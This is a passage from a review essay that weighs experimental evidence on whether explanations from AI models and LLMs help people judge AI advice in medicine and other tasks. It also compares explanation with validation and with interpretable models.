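| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not make them any more accurate. Researchers who asked only about confidence would have credited the explanation with the improvement. The explanation always came last, so some of the added confidence may have come from having more time with the puzzle.

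Ratings and accuracy sometimes agree, but researchers have to measure both to know that. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which used logic questions from a law-school admission test, LLM explanations received the highest ratings for understanding and clarity and also led to the most correct answers.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), people liked the explanations and looked at them, but did not accept more advice than they did without them. The participants were 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses at a hospital. A program suggested six changes to a staff schedule, such as giving a nurse a day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once with brief reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without.

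Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked. When reasons were present, the typical share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Most participants who engaged with the reasons found them useful, and five said they were more willing to act on the advice because of them. Yet participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence was almost the same.

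Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that participants took the reasons as reassurance and checked the schedule less. But a longer text also takes more time to read, which could explain some of the shift in attention. The averages also don't show whether people accepted better suggestions. Someone could accept four suggestions both with and without the reasons, but choose sensible ones only with the reasons. With 16 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

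The same study shows how a comprehension test can reveal a problem that questionnaires miss. Some versions of the staffing forecast had a shaded band around the line that was wider on less certain days. When the researchers asked for the most uncertain day, participants often chose the day when the band was highest instead of widest. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged between 0.28 and 0.50 on the questions about uncertainty, compared with at least 0.94 for finding the days that needed action. Questionnaires on trust, explainability and user experience found no significant difference between versions with and without the band.

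Adding the band also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. Less confidence can be a good result if the forecast is uncertain. But many participants had misread the band, so they may have been unsure about the wrong days.

### What should the explanation be compared with?

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI predictions about medical images. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of the 34 that measured it. But some of the studies compared clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who had no AI, so the prediction, rather than the explanation, may have produced the improvement.

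One study in the review makes it possible to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI (82.5% accuracy), then with a prediction (87.7%), and then with a prediction and an image highlighting the areas that had influenced it (88.5%). The review lists the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among its examples of positive effects, but 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came with the prediction alone, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement, since the neurosurgeons completed the conditions in that order.

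To isolate an explanation's effect, researchers have to give two groups the same prediction and show the explanation to only one of them. Cohen and colleagues did this in a further experiment with 100 people and the visual puzzles. People without AI got 24.6% right, while the four groups with AI predictions got between 53.5% and 60.5%. No kind of explanation made a significant difference compared with the prediction alone, although every kind looked very effective when compared with no AI.

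Even this comparison doesn't show whether people responded to the content of an explanation or just to seeing one. Rollwagen and colleagues cite research on "placebic" explanations, which raise trust without giving any real reason. A third group could receive a text of the same length with no information about the case. If that group trusted and accepted the predictions as much as the group given real explanations, the content of those explanations was probably not responsible for any increase in trust or acceptance.

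A study with no comparison group that works without explanations can also make explanations look harmful. In the review, two of the six studies that explicitly tested safety found negative effects. One of them, the COVID-19 study in Pavia, had no such group.

The tallies also count small and large studies equally. About two thirds of the 51 studies involved ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Three of those eight are less encouraging about explanations. One is the neurosurgeon study, and in another, more detailed explanations made clinicians' diagnoses worse. In the third, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with highlighted images during real shifts but didn't change their diagnoses.

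### Can AI models stand in for human readers?

Good studies need many participants, and doctors' time is expensive. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, propose using multimodal LLMs, which can process images as well as text, as substitute participants in early tests. The researchers tell an LLM to act as a participant, give it the case and one kind of explanation, and have it do the task. They repeat this many times for each kind of explanation, then rank the kinds by the LLM's average results.

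Kenny and colleagues tested 14 LLMs on adapted versions of five published human studies. The tasks were improving a medical prediction model, learning a new subject, predicting people's income, judging advice to rejected loan applicants, and deciding whether to see a recommended film. They compared each LLM's ranking with the human ranking using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average correlation was 0.65, and every LLM had a positive average across the five studies.

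This is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the five studies had only three conditions to rank. Three conditions can be ordered in six ways, and three of those correlate positively with the human order (one at 1 and two at 0.5), so a random order would have a positive correlation half the time. A correlation of 0.5 means that the LLM swapped two neighbouring conditions in the human order.

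In the income study, which was meant to test reliance, people did best when they saw similar past cases, next best with no AI, and worst with a list of feature weights. Nine of the 14 LLMs had a correlation of 0.5 with this ranking, because each ranked either no AI above the similar cases or feature weights above no AI. A hospital relying on one of these nine LLMs would have been wrong about whether one of the two kinds of AI support helped.

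The income study also has the problem found in the imaging review. Its control condition had no AI advice, so, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison measures the advice and the explanation together. They tried a second reliance task, identifying people's professions from short biographies, but left it out of the main results because the LLMs did so well without help. This problem may grow as LLMs improve. An LLM that can solve a case alone has little reason to rely on the advice, so it can't show how a tired doctor would respond to a convincing explanation of a wrong answer.

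Only the study on improving a medical model had used health professionals. Twelve of the 14 LLMs agreed with its ranking at least partly, but two of the newest, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, scored −0.5. Kenny and colleagues found that about 100 responses usually gave a stable ranking, but collecting more responses would not necessarily bring that ranking closer to the human one.

Kenny and colleagues recommend using LLMs to supplement human studies, and suggest testing the most promising explanations on people afterwards. That seems reasonable, because an LLM might help reveal that a draft explanation leaves out a number readers need, or that two versions are too similar to be worth comparing. The evidence so far doesn't support using an LLM to judge whether an explanation will make doctors accept bad advice.

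## Do people decide better when a prediction comes with an explanation?

An explanation can let a doctor catch a single bad input, such as a blank exercise field recorded as zero hours. Regulators have hoped that explanations would protect patients more generally by helping clinicians notice when a model makes a mistake.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published a large test of this idea in 2023. In the study, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at hospitals in 13 states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on the US government patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet. They read each patient's symptoms and test results and looked at a chest X-ray. They judged two patients without AI and six with a model's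 predictions, and about half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
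| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model harmed clinicians' decisions far more than the standard model improved them, and explanations made little difference in either case. With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did about 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations may therefore have undone anywhere from none to more than half of the damage, but even at the upper end, clinicians would have done worse than with no AI.

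### Laypeople judging photos of moles

A biased model can still be right about a particular patient, so Jabbour and colleagues' figures don't fully separate right predictions from wrong ones. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 laypeople whether photos showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photos, and the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

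Everyone saw the AI's prediction and how confident it was. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, similar photos with the same diagnosis, or a text by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. GPT-4V wrote reasons for the prediction after another model had made it.

The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed once they had the AI's help.

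| | AI right | AI wrong | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Across the four formats, the more a format helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong (first two columns). This is what one would expect if the formats differed mainly in how persuasive they were. When the AI was wrong, the LLM text did significantly more harm than the bare prediction. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats.

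These figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the final paper on 4 August 2026 under a new title, and two reports on it give figures that match the preprint's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, puts the gain from LLM text at about 13% and the loss at about 21%. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives 13.4, 21.1 and 14.6. Neither report includes the 8.6-point gain from a correct prediction alone.

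The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered little to laypeople. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was rated poor, people did about 12 points better with LLM text than with a heat map, and 9 points better than with similar photos. In one case, the AI wrongly labelled an unusual but benign mole as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves of the mole didn't match, which is a real warning sign for melanoma and was roughly true of the photo. A layperson can see the mismatch but can't judge whether it is large enough to suggest melanoma.

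### How accurate does the AI have to be?

LLM text can be worth adding despite the larger losses, because a good AI is right much more often than it is wrong. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Compared with the prediction alone, the text gains 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI is right and loses 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it is wrong. If these effects stay the same at every level of accuracy, the text improves decisions when

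$$4.8\,p > 6.5\,(1-p) \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{6.5}{11.3} \approx 58\%$$

The same calculation shows when the AI helps at all. A bare prediction makes laypeople more accurate than they are alone only if p is above 14.6 / 23.2, or about 63%. For a prediction with LLM text, the threshold is 21.1 / 34.5, or about 61%. At 58%, people do equally well with either version, but slightly worse than they would alone. So on average, any AI accurate enough to help these laypeople with a bare prediction would have helped them a little more with the text.

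That average treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the experiment, where the AI was right 83% of the time, the text gained about 4.0 correct decisions per hundred photos when the AI was right and lost about 1.1 when it was wrong. Showing the prediction alone would therefore be better if each correct decision lost did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each one gained did good. This could easily be true for melanoma, where a missed cancer can delay treatment and a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. AI help of all kinds raised accuracy on harmless moles by about 11 percentage points. Half the photos showed melanoma and the average gain was 6 points, so accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point.

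The 58% is also a rough figure. Xu and colleagues' adjusted estimate of the extra harm from LLM text is 4.8 points rather than 6.5, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 9.3. If the gain stays at 4.8 points, that range puts the break-even point anywhere from 6% to 66%. The effects would probably also change, since people who kept seeing an AI make mistakes might start to ignore both its predictions and its reasons.

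An AI can also be accurate overall but fall below the break-even point for some groups of patients. The invented heart-disease model might be right about 85% of patients in general but only half of those who already take blood pressure tablets. A persuasive text would then make decisions about the second group worse, even though the hospital's average improved. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), Zewe quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the skin study, on how much the result depended on the model. Ghassemi explained that wrong predictions hurt laypeople more than right ones helped, but that the team had trained very good models.

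### Did the doctors resist wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: naming the skin disease in each photo without a list of options or any information about the patient. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without AI help, the physicians' first answer was right for only 11.5% of photos, and AI help raised this by 21.5 points. They gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with LLM text, but the difference was not significant.

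When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the formats. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protected the physicians. Physicians check the explanation against an opinion they already have, rather than using it to form one as laypeople do.

This may be true, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. Suppose a photo shows the rash of Lyme disease, the physician first writes "eczema", and the AI wrongly suggests ringworm. If the physician switches to ringworm, the AI has misled them, but their accuracy doesn't change because their first answer was also wrong. The laypeople had only two options and started at about 70%, so any tendency to follow wrong advice showed up readily in their accuracy. Counting how many physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a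 fairer test.

Xu and colleagues compared the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. They called participants deferential if they were correct only on photos that the AI also got right. More of the students were deferential, which fits the idea that expertise protects people. However, someone who can't recognise the disease at all will fail on the photos the AI got wrong, whether or not they pay attention to the AI, so the measure mixes deference with lack of skill. The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople had been less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%).

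There is better evidence that LLM text helped physicians judge whether their own answers were right. With the text, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. This held even when the AI was wrong. A physician who recognizes that their diagnosis may be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, so the text could be useful even if it doesn't improve the diagnosis. For laypeople, however, the text weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

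### Deciding first or seeing the AI first

In half of the skin study's conditions, people decided alone and then saw the AI's advice. In the other half, they saw the advice with the photo, decided, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Everyone had received the same information by the end, and overall accuracy was about the same for both orders, among both laypeople and physicians.

Whether people saw the AI's answer before or after making their own decision seems to have affected who went along with its mistakes. Showing the AI first raised the share of deferential laypeople by an average of 8.4 percentage points, although this was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with LLM text. When physicians decided first, the deferential share was smallest with LLM text, but again the difference was not significant. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians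 commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from the deference measure, which was usually based on two or three photos per person. Overall accuracy was equal, so people who saw the advice first must have roughly made up elsewhere for the accuracy they lost when it was wrong. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice would be more useful where it is especially dangerous for people to make the same mistakes as the AI.

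### Step-by-step reasoning

The most favourable result for LLM explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without an LLM. Each of the other three groups saw a different kind of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with brief reasons or none, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short argument about each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

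| | Brief diagnosis | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no LLM, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's reasons were correct and cases where they weren't. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. The radiologists given step-by-step reasoning also did better than those given a brief diagnosis (by 7.2 points) and those given a list (by 9.7 points).

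However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right this way, compared with 15 for the brief diagnosis and 13 for the first item on the list. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about nine times in ten, so the one extra correct case could have raised their accuracy by up to about 4.5 percentage points, more than half of the advantage that step-by-step explanations had over the brief diagnosis. The three extra correct cases could explain the whole advantage over the list, though the list included the correct answer in 16 cases.

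Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways, with different results. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did significantly better than the other two formats. The second check used only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the brief diagnosis and 77.6% without an LLM, and step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. This check is stricter, but it discards some of the 20 cases, including those where the format may have mattered most.

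Other adjustments weakened the result too. After adjusting for differences between radiologists, such as experience and IT skills, Spitzer and colleagues report that the step-by-step explanation's advantage over the brief diagnosis was 7.0 points and no longer significant at the usual level. Its advantage over the list fell to 3.9 points and was not significant. The paper is confusing here because it also gives 7.0 points as the difference from the group without an LLM. A separate analysis adjusted for reading time and text length, which reduced the gain over no LLM from 12.2 points to 4.6, still a significant difference. That adjustment may go too far, since a step-by-step explanation is bound to be longer and take more time to read.

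Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed far fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, but about as many as those who saw only a brief diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes, but the list may just have been a bad format. They suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop considering others. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, including those it assisted.

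### Can readers judge reasoning they couldn't produce?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who mostly lacked the knowledge to check an LLM's reasoning, unlike radiologists, who can check GPT-4's against what they know about scans. The participants were high-school graduates. They saw maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian university entrance exam, each with an answer from the LLM DeepSeek R1, and said whether the answer was right. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

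One group of 25 people saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups, also of 25, saw the answer with R1's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, a separately written argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
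| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.4%. Exactly half of the answers were right, so accepting more of them indiscriminately would not have raised accuracy, and the gain suggests that some readers could tell good reasoning from bad. The researchers conclude that reasoning persuades people without informing them and makes them accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Their figures support this only for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both.

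One possible explanation is that reasoning that looked muddled was a useful warning. Participants found R1's full reasoning helpful for only 56.5% of problems, the lowest share for any format. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found it helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged more answers correctly when they didn't (66.7% versus 55.8%). The one-sided argument, which another LLM wrote to defend the answer, contained fewer warnings of this kind, and participants rated it the most helpful.

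These results are tentative because each group had only 25 people. Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of five or even ten points could be due to chance. That includes the most promising result, a fall of about seven points in how often people accepted wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides.

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) want to discourage asking models to give users reasons for their answers, and to limit visible reasoning in high-stakes settings. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment. They argue that steps such as "first I identify" and "on reconsidering" make a program look like something that thinks. In their view, people defer to it only if they also believe it knows more than they do, and many people already believe this about AI. They cite an earlier study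 in which some participants responded to an explanation that contradicted established medical facts by saying "the model must know something I don't".

They add that even perfectly faithful reasoning could lead to a wrong answer, and that readers might not reject it. This is a good objection to treating visible reasoning as a safeguard. They also claim, more strongly, that explanations tend to make people follow wrong advice more. The results for laypeople judging moles fit this claim, but neither the radiologists nor the high-school graduates followed more wrong answers when they saw full reasoning than when they saw little or none.

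### More agreement without better judgement

In two other experiments, people agreed with the AI more often when it gave reasons but became little or no better at judging it. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned above a certain income. GPT-4o gave them a prediction, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive text. Its predictions were right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt. After each of their 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

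Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that persuasive texts would lower it. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral text than with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive text had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. It also made them slower to decide.

Marusich and colleagues found that the texts raised agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. They had not planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating. It would explain why accuracy stayed flat, since following more wrong predictions would have cancelled much of the benefit of following more right ones. About 30% of people did better than the AI when given the bare prediction or the neutral text, compared with about 23% when given the persuasive texts, a difference that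 could be chance.

Mishra and colleagues found that explanations of used-car prices raised accuracy by about three points but did not make people better at judging the advice. They also tested a different kind of explanation. Some participants saw only GPT-5.1's overall verdict on whether a car was overpriced. Others also saw what it concluded from the photos alone and from the specifications alone, such as mileage and year.

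| | Overall verdict | Verdict split by data type |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| With explanations | 63.9% | 66.9% |

The table shows the share of correct decisions. Accuracy was about two percentage points higher when the advice was split, but the difference was not statistically significant. With split advice, people followed the AI more often when it was right (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode it less often when it was wrong (35.8% against 41.9%).

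Nearly all of this came from cars where the photos and the specifications led to the same verdict. When people could see this agreement, they followed correct advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%, but overrode wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. Seeing the two verdicts conflict hardly changed people's decisions. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no guide to whether the AI was right. Both verdicts came from the same LLM, so the same mistake could affect both.

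A doctor could make the same error with the invented model. The SHAP values for the patient's age and blood pressure add up to +0.95, and those for smoking and exercise add up to +1.02. Both sums come from one formula, so both could be wrong if the builders fitted it to the wrong patients. But a doctor who saw "medical factors: higher risk" and "lifestyle factors: higher risk" on a screen might take them for two separate opinions that agree.

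### Why do the results differ?

Three of these experiments let us compare decisions made with an explanation to decisions made with only the AI's answer, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The table shows the percentage-point change in correct decisions when an explanation was added, and how accurate the AI would need to be for the explanation to help overall.

| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even accuracy |
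|---|---|---|---|
| LLM text about moles | +4.8 | −6.5 | 58% |
| LLM text about car prices | +4.7 | −2.3 | 33% |
| Argument for an exam answer | +13.6 | −3.8 | 22% |
| Full reasoning for an exam answer | +14.6 | +0.2 | None |

All four explanations helped when the AI was right. They differed in how much harm they did when it was wrong, and most of the figures for wrong advice are small enough to be due to chance. The 58% from the skin study is therefore not a general rule.

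The task may explain why LLM text did the most harm with moles. A text that mentions an irregular border leads people to look for one, and they will probably find it if the photo is ambiguous. Xu and colleagues suggest that naming a feature changes how people see the image. A few sentences are less likely to change used-car buyers' own idea of what a car should cost.

The effect of expertise is harder to assess because the task usually changes along with it. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians and laypeople judged different photos and answered different questions. The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses less than a third of the time in two of the three formats but up to 80% of the time when they saw a list, so expertise evidently doesn't protect people in every format. Medical training didn't protect hospital clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial either. Their accuracy fell by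 more than 11 points when they saw a biased model's predictions.

The AI's accuracy also differed between studies. It was right 75% of the time in the car study and 83% in the skin study, so an explanation could raise people's accuracy just by persuading them to follow the AI more often. In the experiment with exam answers, the AI was wrong half the time, which removed this advantage. That is a fairer test of judgement, but most systems a hospital would buy are right more often.

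The evidence is mixed on whether people should see an AI's advice before forming their own judgment. Xu and colleagues found that people deferred to the AI more when they saw its advice first. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis but barely helped afterwards. These findings could both be true, since early advice has more influence whether it is right or wrong. An experiment that shows the advice only after people have made their own judgment may therefore underestimate both the benefits and the harms in a clinic where the prediction is already on the screen.

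Results also depend on what the explanations are compared with. The review of medical imaging by Ud Din and colleagues looks much more positive than these experiments, with only one of its 34 studies of decisions reporting a negative effect. But some of those studies compared AI with explanations to no AI at all. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. However, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, reports better diagnoses with explanations that resemble a dermatologist's own.

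Most of the LLMs in these experiments are old. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V, Spitzer and colleagues GPT-4, and Marusich and colleagues GPT-4o. Today's models make fewer mistakes, so agreeing with them more often should help more. Their remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, because they come with better arguments and because people get less practice at catching them. Marusich and colleagues generated new texts with more recent LLMs and found them similar enough to expect similar results, but they didn't test the new texts on people. Mishra and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.1 and still found no improvement in people's ability to detect errors.

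Mishra and colleagues offer another reason for the weak results. Their explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict but gave participants no new evidence about the car. An explanation may help more when it leads someone to check a fact. A doctor who reads that a blood pressure of 160 is the main reason for a 60% risk can measure the pressure again. Participants in these experiments worked from photos, scans and written descriptions, and had no patient to examine.

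## Would non-experts be better served by something other than an explanation?

Explanations often make people agree with a model more without making them much better at judging it. A hospital might therefore do better to test the model more thoroughly, replace it with one that doctors can read, or show doctors something other than a recommendation and the reasons for it.

### Can an explanation justify a decision about one patient?

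Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can't support decisions about individual patients, although they can help people study how a model behaves in general. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises the objection that users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient, so they fall back on unsupported intuition. If a heat map highlights part of a lung, a radiologist who sees pneumonia there may assume that the model detected it too, when the model was responding to something else in the same area. Ghassemi and colleagues wanted hospitals to rely instead on validation, which means thoroughly testing a model on patients it did not learn from, including patients at other hospitals.

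Doctors already use some treatments without understanding how they work. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed because it worked. According to *"Just" accuracy?*, the philosopher London argues that accuracy matters most in medical AI because doctors often can't explain why a treatment helps.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with 49 authors, including Ghassemi. They call for a move from explanation to verification. Panels of medical experts would set standards for each specialty, test systems' predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify the systems that pass, and record later mistakes. Patients would then rely on a certified system as they rely on paracetamol, whose mechanism researchers still don't fully understand.

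Part of their case is a logical argument about explanations from a second, simpler model. If the second model matches the black box completely, the hospital can use it and discard the black box. If it doesn't, somebody needs a third model to explain how the two differ, then a fourth, and so on. The first step is sound, but an imperfect match doesn't necessarily require a third model. A straight-line approximation of the invented heart-disease model goes wrong at a blood pressure of 220, but a doctor can still use it for a patient at 160, provided that someone has measured how well it fits there. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, add that scientists learn much from idealised models that are literally false.

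Afroogh and colleagues also consider a compromise in which experts check the explanations as well as the predictions. They reject it because an expert's approval of an unfaithful explanation would only make misinformation look official. But their own proposal is incomplete for doctors treating individual patients. Experts can verify that about six in ten patients with a predicted risk of 60% have heart disease, but a doctor can't tell from that whether a particular patient has it. A doctor who is supposed to verify the prediction for that patient needs something to check it against.

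### What validation leaves to the doctor

More validation can't fully close that gap. Suppose a hospital tests the invented model on 2,000 patients and wants to know how well it works for each combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as taking blood pressure tablets or having diabetes. There are 1,024 combinations, so the test includes an average of about two patients with each. Doctors will regularly see patients whose combination the validation study hardly covered.

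Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals can use both thorough testing and explanations. They also think Ghassemi's objection applies mainly to images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. A glucose level in a patient's record has a clear meaning, so a doctor who reads that it drove the prediction can judge whether that is reasonable. They also reject the comparison with drugs, because hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, since some failures need a person who understands the device.

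The reply about patient records seems right, but it only justifies giving doctors something less than a full explanation. A doctor needs only a plain list of the model's inputs to notice that the exercise field is blank. SHAP values would mainly help the doctor decide which inputs to check first, which is more useful with 25 inputs than with four.

Explanations can also expose faults that average accuracy hides. The pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk would have passed a test on past records, because those patients had done better, thanks to their more aggressive treatment. Only a trial that used the model to send people home would have revealed the danger, and it would have harmed patients. Reading what the model had learned was quicker and safer. Ghassemi would probably agree, since the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on one of Ghassemi's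 talks, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether doctors should see explanations during a consultation.

Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with a prediction and a heat map than with the prediction alone. They were also better at both following right predictions and overruling wrong ones. Heat maps added 0.8 points for neurosurgeons reading brain scans, and nobody has worked out which conditions account for the difference. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining explanations with information about who built the system, what data it learned from and where it is known to fail, which is much of what a good validation report contains.

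### Using a simple model directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for important decisions. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a completely faithful one would be the model itself. It may also reveal very little. Afroogh and colleagues describe Rudin's example of a dog photo whose heat maps looked almost the same whether they explained the label "husky" or the label "flute".

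The invented model is already simple, and multiplying its weights by ten turns it into a points score. A patient gets five points for each decade over 40, four for each 10 mmHg over 120, nine for smoking, and minus three for each weekly hour of exercise. The patient with the 60% risk scores 5 + 16 + 9 − 6 = 24, and a score of 20 or more means a risk of at least 50%. The doctor can see the reasons for the prediction in the points, because the model makes the prediction by adding them up.

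Scores for use at the bedside usually have smaller numbers, and rounding can change which patients are classed as high-risk. Suppose the hospital gives one point per decade, one per 10 mmHg, two for smoking and minus one per hour of exercise, and calls five or more high-risk. The patient scores 1 + 4 + 2 − 2 = 5 and is still high-risk. Among the hospital's 980 patients, this score agrees with the original model for 97%. But it misses 32 of the 106 patients (30%) whom the original model classes as high-risk, and these account for all the disagreements. The rounded score subtracts too much for exercise. A builder could choose better numbers, but would have to test the rounded score as well as the formula behind it.

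Simple models can be as accurate as complex ones. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model by Letham and colleagues that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as the scores doctors already used. Such a model is harder to build for X-rays, which have no short list of features to score.

People can misunderstand a model even when they can read it. A doctor can add up the points correctly and still assume that an extra hour of exercise will lower this patient's risk by three points' worth, when the weight only reflects a pattern in past records. Afroogh and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues showing that even trained professionals could misread and over-trust InterpretML, a tool for making models readable. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, cites experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as evidence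 that more transparency can make a model harder to understand. Using a readable model, as Rudin recommends, guarantees that the reasons given are faithful to the model, but doctors still have to interpret them.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects more to the recommendation than to the explanation. Most decision software recommends an option and defends it, which Miller argues makes people fixate on that option. Miller instead proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering but does not recommend one. A doctor names a possible diagnosis, sees the evidence on both sides, and then tries another. Miller recommends this for important decisions that a person has to answer for and has time to think about, so it would not suit a cardiac-arrest alarm.

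When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. That shows only what people find appealing. Miller also describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants least liked the designs that best reduced over-reliance.

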